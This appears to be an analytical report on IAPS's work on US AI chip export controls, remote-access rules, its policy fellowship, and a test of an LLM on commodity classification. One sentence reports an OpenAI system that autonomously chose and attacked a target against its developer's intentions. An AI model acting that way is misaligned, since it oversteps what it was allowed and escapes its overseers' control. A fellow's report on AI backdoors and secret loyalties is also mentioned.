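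In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any. Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Part of the delay came from Beijing, which was issuing its own import licenses. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Reuters later learned that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

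Sales then grew quickly. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s, or 9% of the number BIS had approved by May. It is also between 13% and 35% of what China can make in a year, by the Institute for Progress's estimates, so the sales could no longer fairly be called "trivial." If the government collected its 25% fee on every sale, it would receive about $600 million. That is less than a tenth of IAPS's maximum, but more than twice BIS's budget for fiscal 2026.

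On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the stop was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no such sales, but its forecasts have been a poor guide to them. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August the company also expected no data center revenue from China. Nvidia made the $2.4 billion in that quarter.

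IAPS was therefore right about how many chips BIS would approve but wrong, so far, about how many would arrive. It had written that Nvidia could easily meet the cap if BIS approved the applications, which overlooked the possibility that Beijing would limit imports. Beijing's restrictions also weakened the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, since it is hard to maintain dependence when the government tells companies not to buy the product. James reported that domestic chips were already taking over the market when the first H200s arrived. Kessler's defense that the sales were too small to worry about also undermined the policy, because such small sales would not create dependence. A longer period of open trade might have had more effect, but neither government allowed one.

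### Renting a chip without importing it

Chinese companies have had much less trouble renting American chips than buying them. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Malaysia, it sends data over the internet and gets results back. An export license controls where an item goes, and the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS has long held that providing such a service is not an export, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites advisory opinions to that effect from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

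The practice is widespread. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model that Nvidia can't sell to China at all. A B200 has roughly 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, so the deal gave Tencent the equivalent of about 34,000 H200s, over three times as many as several of its rivals had each bought. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that at least 11 state-linked Chinese organizations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Many Chinese customers have signed contracts reserving computing power for five to seven years.

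IAPS cites reports that China could be renting 670,000 H100 equivalents. If so, renting supplies about as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, and about eight times as much as Nvidia's licensed sales in the autumn quarter. The comparison is rough because the rental and smuggling figures are both uncertain, but it suggests that renting was by far the more important legal route, though it attracted less attention from Congress than licensed sales.

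BIS had some control over rented chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS could attach conditions to the license for shipping Nvidia hardware to a data center in Malaysia, for example. If the shipment needs no license, BIS cannot impose conditions this way. A Chinese company can also rent from a cloud provider inside the United States, where there is no export to license. Carnegie thinks this probably happens too, but that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because American authorities can more easily gather intelligence in the United States.

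### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled chips. If a Chinese company wanted to rent a cluster of these chips in a foreign data center, the Commerce Department could require a license after determining that the access was a risk to national security (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). BIS could then penalize American and foreign companies that provided access without a license.

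The House passed its version on January 12, 2026, the day before BIS released the H200 policy. David McCormick, a Republican, had introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025 with another Republican and two Democrats. It went to the Senate Banking Committee (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), to which IAPS addressed its recommendations. In June, FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for hawkish foreign policies, was still urging passage, arguing that controls on physical chips are not enough if Chinese companies can use the same chips through the cloud. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

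The House bill applies to any item under the export regulations and any foreign person, although the Secretary of Commerce must first find that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* says this requirement suggests that the bill may not affect every cloud service. The Senate version covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and applies only to the governments and companies of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and to other people under their jurisdiction.

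IAPS's main criticism of the Senate bill concerns the kinds of cloud service it covers. NIST distinguishes three:

| Service | What the customer rents | House bill | Senate bill | IAPS's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Processors and storage on which to run its own software | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Platform | A managed system for building and running its own applications, including AI models | Apparently covered | Not covered | Covered |
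| Software | A finished application, such as a chatbot | Apparently covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The Senate bill would let BIS require a license for a company that rents bare servers to train a model, but not if the company trained the same model on a managed platform, where the provider looks after the servers. IAPS therefore suggests adding platforms to the definition, along with any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. It would keep the limit to the Commerce Control List, so that the government doesn't gain power over ordinary software services.

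The addition closes an obvious gap, but the word "operate" is broad. A customer who sends questions to a hosted model is arguably operating it, and a future administration could use that reading to control access to the models themselves. This would blur IAPS's distinction between platforms and finished software.

IAPS knows that model access is a current issue. In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter applied to sending a model out of the United States "in any manner", but it wasn't clear whether this included letting someone use it online. Anthropic shut down access to the models, apparently because it thought online use was included. IAPS doesn't rule out covering finished software. It suggests that Congress could use the bill to define what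 BIS may control, so that officials rely less on powers written for other purposes.

### The cloud framework and the November rule

In *Cloud Compute: A Policy Escalation Framework*, IAPS recommends that BIS publish a rule on cloud computing without waiting for Congress, and offers a framework for escalating the policy. Its reason is that Chinese developers and large cloud companies already rent enough American computing power outside China to build leading models.

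A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 regulates the chips themselves, which avoids the old question of whether a cloud service is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a license if they know that a data center will use it to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, access becomes significant above a combined TPP of 12,000,000.

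This threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low. About 760 H200s, with a TPP of 15,800 each, would reach it, as would about 330 B200s, with a TPP of about 36,000 each. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan would have about 45 times the threshold TPP.

BIS anticipated some ways around the rule. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster among smaller buildings, because BIS adds together data centers that share resources and work as a unit. An operator also needs a license to switch chips bought for a permitted customer to a Chinese one, even if it had no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content doesn't apply. The same rule added the license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion.

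Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they will "face future export restrictions". This is a sharp change from May 31, when BIS (2026) issued guidance assuring legitimate data center operators who otherwise followed the regulations that they did not have to stop their existing activities.

The rule carries out IAPS's main recommendation on cloud computing, and the deadline lets BIS escalate against operators who don't comply. The rule is milder than the ban on remote access that IAPS requested in *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips*, since BIS can still grant licenses and small rentals don't need them. But BIS's announcement doesn't link the rule to IAPS. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule and that it was also "written by" them, which is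 unusual in an agency's press release about its own regulation.

There were other reasons to act. Congress was pursuing the same goal through RASA, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* indicates that such a rule had long been expected. The scandal explains the timing better than any think tank's report does, since the rule came out a few days after Huang resigned over his personal conduct, while lawmakers were asking why smuggling had gone unpunished.

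### What the rule could change

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This supports IAPS's premise that a shortage of computing power slows Chinese AI, though the forecast comes from anonymous sources and Moonshot may find chips elsewhere. If it is roughly right, closing the rental market would add about six months to each Moonshot release cycle, a long delay given that Chinese models trail American ones by about that much.

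Cloud companies have objected mainly to the disruption. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, they built their compliance systems on the understanding, held for nearly twenty years, that selling computing power was not an export. A provider that used to check where its hardware went would now have to find out who ultimately owns each customer and add up the computing power that all its Chinese customers use. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data center projects contestable, so the dispute could go to court. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

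Providers with long contracts have the strongest grounds to complain, since they borrowed and built assuming that renting to Chinese companies was legal. The Southeast Asian data center market could exceed $30 billion by 2030, and much of its capacity is meant for Chinese customers. However, if AI chips are as scarce as IAPS believes, providers should be able to find other customers, though perhaps at a lower price. American cloud companies have invested more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. They may even gain, since the new license requirement for those countries exempts American-owned users.

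Enforcement will be difficult because the rule applies only to people who know what a data center will do with the chips, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary that looks independent. It could also rent 700 H200s in each of 20 unconnected data centers, for a total of 14,000 chips, and stay under every threshold. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites would make them count as one. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each site can answer its own users. The rule also has a "commercial recommender" exception, evidently for systems that choose which videos or products to show people, and a provider would struggle to confirm that a customer was using the chips for nothing else.

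BIS still has more leverage over these providers than over a company in China that has bought its chips. A data center in Malaysia needs a steady supply of new Nvidia hardware to stay in business, so BIS can credibly threaten to cut off that supply. The Malaysian government can also let inspectors in.

The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to restrict rentals of chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company that can no longer rent in Malaysia could try an American provider instead, and BIS would probably need RASA to stop that rental.

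## The fellowship

Few people know enough about both AI chips and export law to draft rules on remote access to computing power, and IAPS trains some of them through its AI Policy Fellowship. The paid, three-month program is for people who want to work on AI policy, many of whom come from other fields. Some former fellows have joined its compute team, and others have gone to organizations that publish on the same questions, such as RAND and the Institute for Progress.

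### Two weeks in Washington, ten with a mentor

The next round runs from February 22 to May 14, 2027, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Fellows spend the first two weeks together in Washington, where they take classes on AI systems and policy, meet their mentors and attend briefings. They then work on a project for ten weeks in Washington, at the institute's London office or remotely. They meet their mentor and an IAPS manager every week and present the project at the end.

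Fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000. Those who work in Washington or London get another $3,000. IAPS can't sponsor visas, so only people who already have the right to work in the United States can spend all 12 weeks in Washington. The institute expects to choose up to 45 people. If the share of senior fellows is the same as in 2026, stipends for a full group would total about $900,000, or roughly a sixth of what the institute's largest funder gives it in a year.

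The program now has two tracks. On the Research track, a fellow chooses a question with a supervisor in the first weeks, then does most of the analysis and writing, aiming to produce a publishable report. The Applied track is for people who prefer practical policy work, such as organizing workshops or helping to evaluate grant applications. IAPS recommends it to people with experience in areas like government or event planning, and to researchers who want to stop doing research.

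Most fellows join work that their mentor is already doing. IAPS matches fellows with mentors' projects based on their interests and skills, and the mentor has the final say. It accepts only a few independent projects in each round. This is sensible for such a short program, since a newcomer could easily spend ten weeks finding an unanswered question, but it lets established researchers largely decide what new researchers will study. The mentors in 2026 included Onni Aarne and Amanda El-Dakhakhni of IAPS and Mauricio Baker of RAND, who works on how to verify international agreements on AI.

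The projects vary a good deal. In the first round, in 2024, Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, worked with Christian Chung, who had been a US government foreign affairs analyst for over a decade. They studied how well the major powers can monitor each other's AI development. Another fellow, Christopher Covino, wrote about how the AI industry might regulate itself, using the electricity industry as a model.

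### Selection and growth

The first round had twelve fellows, according to IAPS. The comparison below covers the next three rounds. The 2025 stipends and dates come from NoticeBard, a website for academic announcements, and those for 2026 come from a notice posted by Rutgers University.

| Round | Dates | Fellows | Stipend | Location after the first two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | September 1 to November 21 | 29 | $15,000 or $22,000 | Washington or remote |
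| 2026 | June 1 to August 21 | 28 | $15,000 or $22,000 | Washington or remote |
| Spring 2027 | February 22 to May 14 | up to 45 | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | Washington, London or remote |

The format has changed little. Each round lasts 12 weeks and begins with two weeks in Washington, though the announcements for 2025 and 2026 did not mention separate tracks. The stipend for 2027 is 20% higher for fellows and 9% higher for senior fellows. A fellow in Washington will receive $21,000 in all. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization with a similar program, offers the same amount in its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. The two programs overlap by several weeks, so they are competing for some of the same people.

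In its review of 2025, IAPS confirmed that it had chosen that year's 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, or about one in 193. If as many people applied for 45 places, about one in 124 would be accepted.

Other programs also attracted interest. Applications to a research fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI were 9.5 times higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*. GovAI had a record 74 people in its three-month program in 2025, more than twice as many as IAPS. Some of the 5,600 applicants probably sent the same material to several programs, so the low acceptance rate is better evidence of how many people want to enter the field than of how good this program is.

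For 2027, applicants who pass the first stage complete a written task and record a short interview. A live interview follows. IAPS says it looks mainly for good judgment and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. It doesn't expect technical expertise or previous policy work, but interest and fluency in its research topics are key to selection.

The fellows are at very different stages of their careers. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists ten senior fellows and 18 others, among them a second-year undergraduate, a Marine Corps pilot and Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on a global agreement on AI ethics. More than half of the 2026 fellows extended their stay by four to 12 weeks.

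### Five fellows

Tao Burga joined the first round soon after graduating from Brown University, where he had compared the behavior of people and language models to study the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. As a fellow he co-wrote the CNAS paper on security features in chips. He then became a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP). According to IFP's *Tao Burga*, he is now a technology fellow there and works on export controls and AI security. Chips were a different subject from his work at Brown, so the fellowship may well have changed the direction of his career.

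It is less clear how Hamish Low, the former telecoms analyst on the compute team, came to his job. IAPS's page *Hamish Low* mentions both GovAI's summer fellowship and the institute's own, and either could have led to it.

Dave Banerjee already had much of the relevant background. According to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, he studied cryptography as part of a computer science degree, worked as a security engineer and was a research manager at ERA, which runs its own AI safety fellowship. As a fellow, he wrote the report on backdoors and secret loyalties with Aarne. IAPS then hired him as a researcher, and he is now also a mentor at MATS.

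Sumaya Nur Adan was advising the British government on AI risk when she became an IAPS fellow in 2024. Her project was about the international network of AI safety institutes. She later co-founded CASA, which works on giving more countries access to advanced AI without weakening security, as its *Centre for AI Security and Access* explains. She had already studied how countries could share the benefits of AI before she came to IAPS. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan* mentions research on the subject during a summer fellowship at GovAI, and Wiaterek's *publications*, a list kept by one of her co-authors, includes a benefit-sharing framework from December 2025. CASA therefore seems to draw more on this earlier interest than on her fellowship project. IAPS may have helped in another way, since its parent charity, Rethink Priorities, hosts CASA.

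Yvette Bourcicot had the most senior government career of the five. She was Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army for Manpower and Reserve Affairs when the Association of the United States Army announced a ceremony in May 2024 (*Honoring Army Civilians*). She had also co-written the Defense Department's first governance framework for weapons that use AI. As a fellow in 2026, she worked with The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, on putting state AI safety laws into practice and on bringing senior people together to develop verification tools. She can hardly have needed IAPS to introduce her to people in Washington, and the institute probably gained as much from her contacts as she did from its training.

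### What the program can take credit for

These careers don't show what would have happened without the fellowship. A program that accepts one applicant in 193 will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. At least five of the 2026 fellows had already been through a similar program, which suggests that many were entering the field before IAPS chose them.

The best evidence that the fellowship has an effect comes from three less prominent fellows. In 2024 Amin Oueslati, Jonathan Schmidt and Tereza Zoumpalova did their projects with The Future Society. Oueslati and Schmidt worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Zoumpalova led a public consultation before the Paris AI summit. All three then took jobs there. They might have found work in AI policy anyway, but an employer takes less of a risk in hiring someone it has watched work for three months. The fellowship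 probably affects where people work more than whether they enter the field.

IAPS could learn more about the fellowship's effect by following the applicants who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place. Suppose that a year later 70% of the fellows and 40% of the near misses had jobs in AI policy. With 29 people in each group, the gap would be about 2.4 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be luck. A gap of 15 points would be only about 1.2 times its standard error, so one round would be too small to detect a moderate effect. The interviewers would also have preferred the fellows to the near misses, and that difference could explain part of any gap. Drawing lots among the last few applicants would solve that problem, though mentors who want to choose their own fellows might not accept it.

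### Technical knowledge for officials

The main argument for such programs is that governments lack people who understand AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. It told the Washington Examiner that it gives policymakers "deeply needed technical talent" and takes no policy positions. One of its fellows, a data scientist, worked at BIS on whether export controls could reduce risks from combining AI with biology, and received an offer to stay in government. Such expertise would be useful at BIS, which is short of staff.

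In 2025, IAPS also mapped the gaps in AI security expertise across the federal government and proposed a way to bring in extra experts during a crisis.

The institute's own program reaches officials less directly than Horizon's, because its fellows work with mentors, often at think tanks. Seven of the twelve fellows in the 2024 round went, or planned to go, to think tanks and other nonprofits that work on AI, and one went to Microsoft. None had moved into a new government job when IAPS published its list, although the institute says some alumni have since done so. The 2026 round was more directly connected to government, with at least four fellows from the British, Australian and American governments. Those who already advise ministers or fly for the Marine Corps can use what they learn in their current jobs.

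### A network that trains its successors

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that Horizon's placements amounted to the AI industry putting its own staff in Congress to write the rules, which he called a conflict of interest. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz similarly warned that AI specialists on loan to the Biden administration might serve their organizations' funders instead of the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Ben Buchanan, who was on loan to the White House from Georgetown, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff.

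Neither man was talking about IAPS, and the charge fits IAPS less well because it doesn't place fellows in congressional offices. But it lets a few exceptional candidates keep their day jobs during the fellowship. If one of them were an official working on chip rules, a stipend from a think tank that lobbies for stricter ones would be awkward.

The more relevant worry for IAPS is that a small group will keep choosing people who think as they do. Matsakis reported in October 2023 that IAPS was already coordinating with CNAS, which had also received money from Open Philanthropy. A year later Burga, then a fellow, wrote his paper with CNAS. A draft of the IAPS page for the 2025 round listed him and Zoumpalova among its "featured experts", a year after they had been fellows. Severin Field, a 2026 fellow, came to IAPS after the MATS program, where Banerjee now mentors.

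Research on the wider field describes the same pattern. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community attracts people and spreads its ideas, including through career advice and online forums. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close networks and shared jargon gave a fairly small community a lot of influence over policy, but could also lead its members to think alike. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) adds that AI safety fellowships train junior researchers effectively but pass on the field's narrow choice of methods. It attributes that narrow choice partly to cost, since a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

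That criticism of methods applies only partly to IAPS, whose recent fellows include lawyers, philosophers and a professor of public administration. But people from different professions can share assumptions about AI. The institute's selection criteria may encourage this, because an interviewer convinced that advanced AI is dangerous could easily decide that a sceptic lacks an aptitude for understanding its implications. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, but that doesn't rule out this kind of unconscious preference.

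It is also hard to say how much the program changes anyone's mind. As the Washington Examiner points out, donors often support people who already agree with them. If most fellows would have entered AI policy with the same opinions anyway, IAPS can claim less credit for their careers, and its critics have less reason to accuse it of indoctrination. The fellowship would still matter, because it gives fellows three months' pay and introductions in Washington that people whose views are less popular with donors may not get.

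The program has some room for disagreement. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a philosopher in the 2026 round, studies when racing toward advanced AI stops being in a country's interest. His conclusions could well conflict with the institute's case for preserving an American lead.

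## How technical findings become proposals for officials

The finding that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024 tells an official that smugglers are evading export controls. To act on it, the official also needs to know who should do what, and under which legal power. BIS can write a rule if it already has the power; otherwise Congress has to pass a bill, and someone has to draft the clause. The official also needs a cost, a number of staff and a timetable, because BIS can't start a program without funding from Congress and staff who are free to run it.

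The institute's proposal for private auditors comes closest to supplying all of this, since it includes estimates of how many staff BIS would need and how many months it would take to start. The 2024 paper on location checks was less complete because it gave a cost but did not specify who would run the system. CSET proposed an answer only two years later.

### Reports, briefs and comments

In its launch statement, IAPS promised "deep research" and quick briefings on whatever decision-makers needed at the time. The long reports contain most of the estimates and technical detail, and some are also written for the people who would carry out the policy. Avellar and Grunewald call their comparison of verification methods an implementation guide and discuss how each method could work within BIS's existing regulations.

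A brief on a single bill is narrower. For the Remote Access Security Act, IAPS sets out three options for which items to control: AI chips alone, everything on the Commerce Control List, or everything under the export regulations. It recommends the second and supplies replacement wording for the clause on cloud services. In its brief on rewards for whistleblowers, IAPS asks Congress to change "pending" to "outstanding" in one subsection. A committee lawyer can copy such edits into a bill, but they are useful only if the committee already accepts the bill's purpose.

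IAPS also comments formally on agencies' plans. When BIS proposed that developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to it, IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended also letting companies' employees and outsiders report voluntarily. After an OpenAI system autonomously chose and attacked a target, against the company's intentions, IAPS wrote questions that Congress could put to the whole industry without passing a law or spending much money.

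IAPS has released some of its main work on chips through better-known publishers. Grunewald's article on whistleblowers appeared in Lawfare, which covers national security law, and CNAS published the 2025 smuggling paper. *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Aarne and colleagues published with CNAS in January 2024, recommended that the White House issue an executive order creating a group of agencies, led by NIST, to coordinate policy on security features in chips. An official is more likely to open a CNAS report than one from a small institute founded a few months earlier. However, this can make the same few researchers look like two institutions that reached the same conclusion separately.

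### The comment on the Diffusion Framework

BIS invited comments on the AI Diffusion Framework until mid-May 2025 and received 67 (Federal Register, 2025), few enough for officials to read them all. Anthropic's was among the most favorable. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated April 29, urged the administration to keep and strengthen the framework.

IAPS expected the administration to replace the framework, and its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* advises the administration on a "strong, streamlined successor". The comment describes the existing rule in the past tense, as "an attempt to steer AI diffusion". IAPS had posted it by May 12. On May 13, BIS announced that it was rescinding the framework, which it called overly bureaucratic, according to Freshfields' *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule,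 Issues Notice of “High Probability” Enforcement* (2025).

In the comment, IAPS started from its usual premise that compute limits progress in AI, so whoever controls the chips can influence which countries gain power from AI. As evidence that the existing controls worked, it cited a January 2025 Epoch AI count in which only three of 29 models trained on the scale of GPT-4 were Chinese. It added that Chinese developers had increased training compute more slowly than American ones since the release of ChatGPT, and that the heads of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba had acknowledged the effect of the controls.

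Three in 29 is about 10%, close to the 15% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity that IAPS attributes to China elsewhere. This fits the view that compute limits how many large models a country can train. But it doesn't show how much of China's compute shortage the export controls caused, and a count of large training runs misses models trained with less compute, like DeepSeek-V3.

IAPS then argued that weak enforcement was undermining the controls, citing smuggled chips and the dies that TSMC made for Huawei. It asked BIS to pursue three objectives in the next rule:

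- Steer the distribution of American compute around the world so as to preserve the American lead.
- Make importing countries, including allies, uphold US export controls or face strict limits on imports, and use existing technology such as location verification to catch illegal re-exports.
- Protect important AI models stored abroad, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the compute that trained it.

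The second objective is stricter toward allies than the framework was. The closest allies had faced almost no restrictions under the framework (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but IAPS would have made an ally's access depend on its conduct. That makes sense if smugglers go wherever the checks are weakest, but BIS would have to judge whether a country such as Japan was enforcing American law well enough. Such judgments could easily cause the diplomatic friction that the administration disliked in the framework.

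Writing for the framework's successor was reasonable, since a defense of the framework would have been out of date within a day, but no worldwide replacement followed.

### Testing a language model on BIS's paperwork

In 2026 IAPS examined a more routine task, finding a product's classification number on the Commerce Control List. In 3A090, the number for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the last three digits for the kind of item. Exporters can classify a product themselves or ask BIS to classify it down to the subparagraph.

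IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* examines whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do some of the work of classifying products. Exporters surveyed by CSIS in April 2026 had complained of longer delays and less openness at BIS, and IAPS hoped that automation would give licensing officers more time. Automation may save less time than IAPS hopes. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the agency was scrutinizing applications more closely, and faster classification wouldn't shorten that scrutiny.

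The researchers gave example questions to one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with a tool for looking up federal regulations. They looked for patterns in the answers and did not calculate an accuracy rate. For one item, the model combined the control list with definitions from another part of the regulations. For another, it identified the product from a physical description of some components. It recognized an Nvidia Vera Rubin board from a picture alone and one of ASML's EUV machines from a name that a researcher had mistyped. Its unit conversions were accurate.

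The main weakness IAPS noticed was that the questions could give away their answers. In one answer, the model wrote that the measurements in the description were the same ones used in a particular entry on the list. This can happen when someone who knows the answer writes a short description, while a real application may include long datasheets full of irrelevant numbers.

Success with some of the best-known machines in the industry is also weak evidence that a model could do the job. The model didn't seem to search the web for the ASML machine, so it had probably learned about it in training. IAPS points out that BIS settled the classification of familiar products long ago and mostly needs help with rare or ambiguous ones, which a model is less likely to have read about.

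IAPS says the acceptable number of errors is zero. It argues that having an officer review a model's answers would save no labor, because checking a classification takes as much work as making one. It concludes that a model must be at least as reliable as a human officer, which is a lower standard than zero errors unless officers never make mistakes.

A few questions can't show that a model meets either standard. If errors are independent, a model that is wrong 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, BIS would need about 300 correct answers in a row (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05), preferably on difficult products.

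The claim about review is probably too strong. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has a project based on the opposite assumption. Its *Assisted Export Control Compliance (AECC)* describes AI agents that help a human specialist decide whether a product meets the technical specifications of an entry on the control list. If the software finds the relevant passages, the specialist can check them without searching the whole list. IAPS is right that this doesn't remove all the work, because the specialist still has to make sure no other entry fits better.

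IAPS recommends that BIS run a pilot with realistic documents. Under M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House budget office, classification would normally count as a high-impact use of AI and have to meet extra requirements. Section 4(a)(i) exempts pilots, so IAPS proposes that BIS ask the Commerce Department's chief AI officer to certify one. License applications contain sensitive information, so IAPS suggests ChatGPT Enterprise, which has the necessary federal security authorization. IAPS tested a different company's product, so the pilot would start almost from scratch.

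The pilot would measure the models' accuracy, identify their common errors and look for other uses of AI at BIS. It should also measure how often licensing officers make mistakes on the same items, because BIS couldn't otherwise tell whether a model was as reliable as the officers. IAPS calls the work low-cost but gives no budget, staffing estimate or deadline, which is a minor omission for a small trial with software that BIS already has.

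### What former BIS staff add

The site credits the classification brief to Maxwell Roberts, who used to work on chip controls at BIS. A researcher from outside the agency could have run the same test, but might not have known that classification takes up officers' time or which software may handle license applications. Cassia King, also from BIS, wrote the brief on remote access, which relies on advisory opinions showing how the agency interprets its own powers. Arguing that BIS could simply reinterpret the law would have been less useful to Congress, because the agency had rejected that reading for years.

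This experience could also make IAPS too sympathetic to the agency's view that it mostly needs more money and better tools. Avellar and Grunewald cite two articles in which Roberts advises BIS on how to spend its larger budget and make better use of data. But more money and better data would not by themselves fix the late reviews the inspector general found.

### From research to a two-sentence summary

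King's memo *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips* brings together several years of work. In its summary, IAPS says in one sentence that the export controls have gaps and makes four requests in another. The research behind each request is quite uncertain.

| Request | Finding behind it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit remote access to controlled chips | Chinese companies may rent 670,000 H100 equivalents | Whether the reports behind this figure are right |
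| Introduce mechanisms to prevent smuggling | Smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024 | The range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Limit licenses for the H200 | The rules allow sales of about 890,000 | How many Beijing will let companies buy |
| Work with allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment | China may make 1–2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026 | How soon China can build its own machines |

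The short summary understandably omits all of these doubts. This does little harm when the right decision would be the same anyway. For example, auditors would cost so little compared with the chips that BIS could justify them even if smuggling were near the bottom of the range. But a complete ban on remote access would hurt cloud companies and their customers, so an official should know how firm the figure of 670,000 is before choosing a ban over a license requirement.

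The summary also overstates what the research offers. The memo's second request is for mechanisms to "prevent" smuggling, but Avellar and Grunewald write that most of their mechanisms detect violations, which BIS must still investigate and punish. An official who buys a location system expecting it to prevent smuggling could neglect to hire investigators.

The shorter briefs include only some of the uncertainty in IAPS's estimates. In the whistleblower brief, IAPS writes that smugglers "likely" took hundreds of thousands of chips to China in two years, but leaves out the range. The brief on remote access is less careful. In the main text, IAPS writes that rented chips could increase China's compute by "at least 60 percent" in 2026, but an endnote gives the increase as "about 60 percent" if the reports of 670,000 chips are correct.

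### Quick answers and private advice

BIS released its H200 policy on January 13, 2026, and IAPS had published a memo about it by January 16. To work that fast, IAPS took its estimate of the sales cap from CNAS and its figures for Chinese production from the Institute for Progress. The memo was immediately useful to congressional staff who needed to understand the policy's conditions. IAPS wrote in the memo that the sales would double China's access to AI compute, but by late March it was putting the increase at over 250%.

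Slower work can come too late. Grunewald and Fist's estimate of chip smuggling in 2024 came out in mid-2025, after the chips had gone. IAPS can reasonably do both quick and slow work if it later corrects the numbers in its quick memos, since a congressional office may keep using the first figure it was given.

Readers outside government can check only what IAPS publishes. IAPS mentions "nonpublic work" in its launch statement, and on its home page it offers advice to Congress, the executive branch and industry. Officials have good reasons to want advice in private, where they can show a researcher an unfinished rule or admit they don't understand something, and where the researcher can be franker about a weak proposal.

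But outsiders can't tell whether the private advice matches the public reports, or what each company heard about a coming rule. The ban on corporate money removes one reason to favor a company, but a company can still gain an advantage from what it learns in these conversations. Once a decision is final, IAPS could publish the subjects of its briefings, the agencies that received them, and any estimates it used. Anyone can compare the two versions of the 60% figure because IAPS printed the endnote, but only the official who asked for help could catch a similar slip in a private briefing.

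## Where the recommendations appeared in US policy

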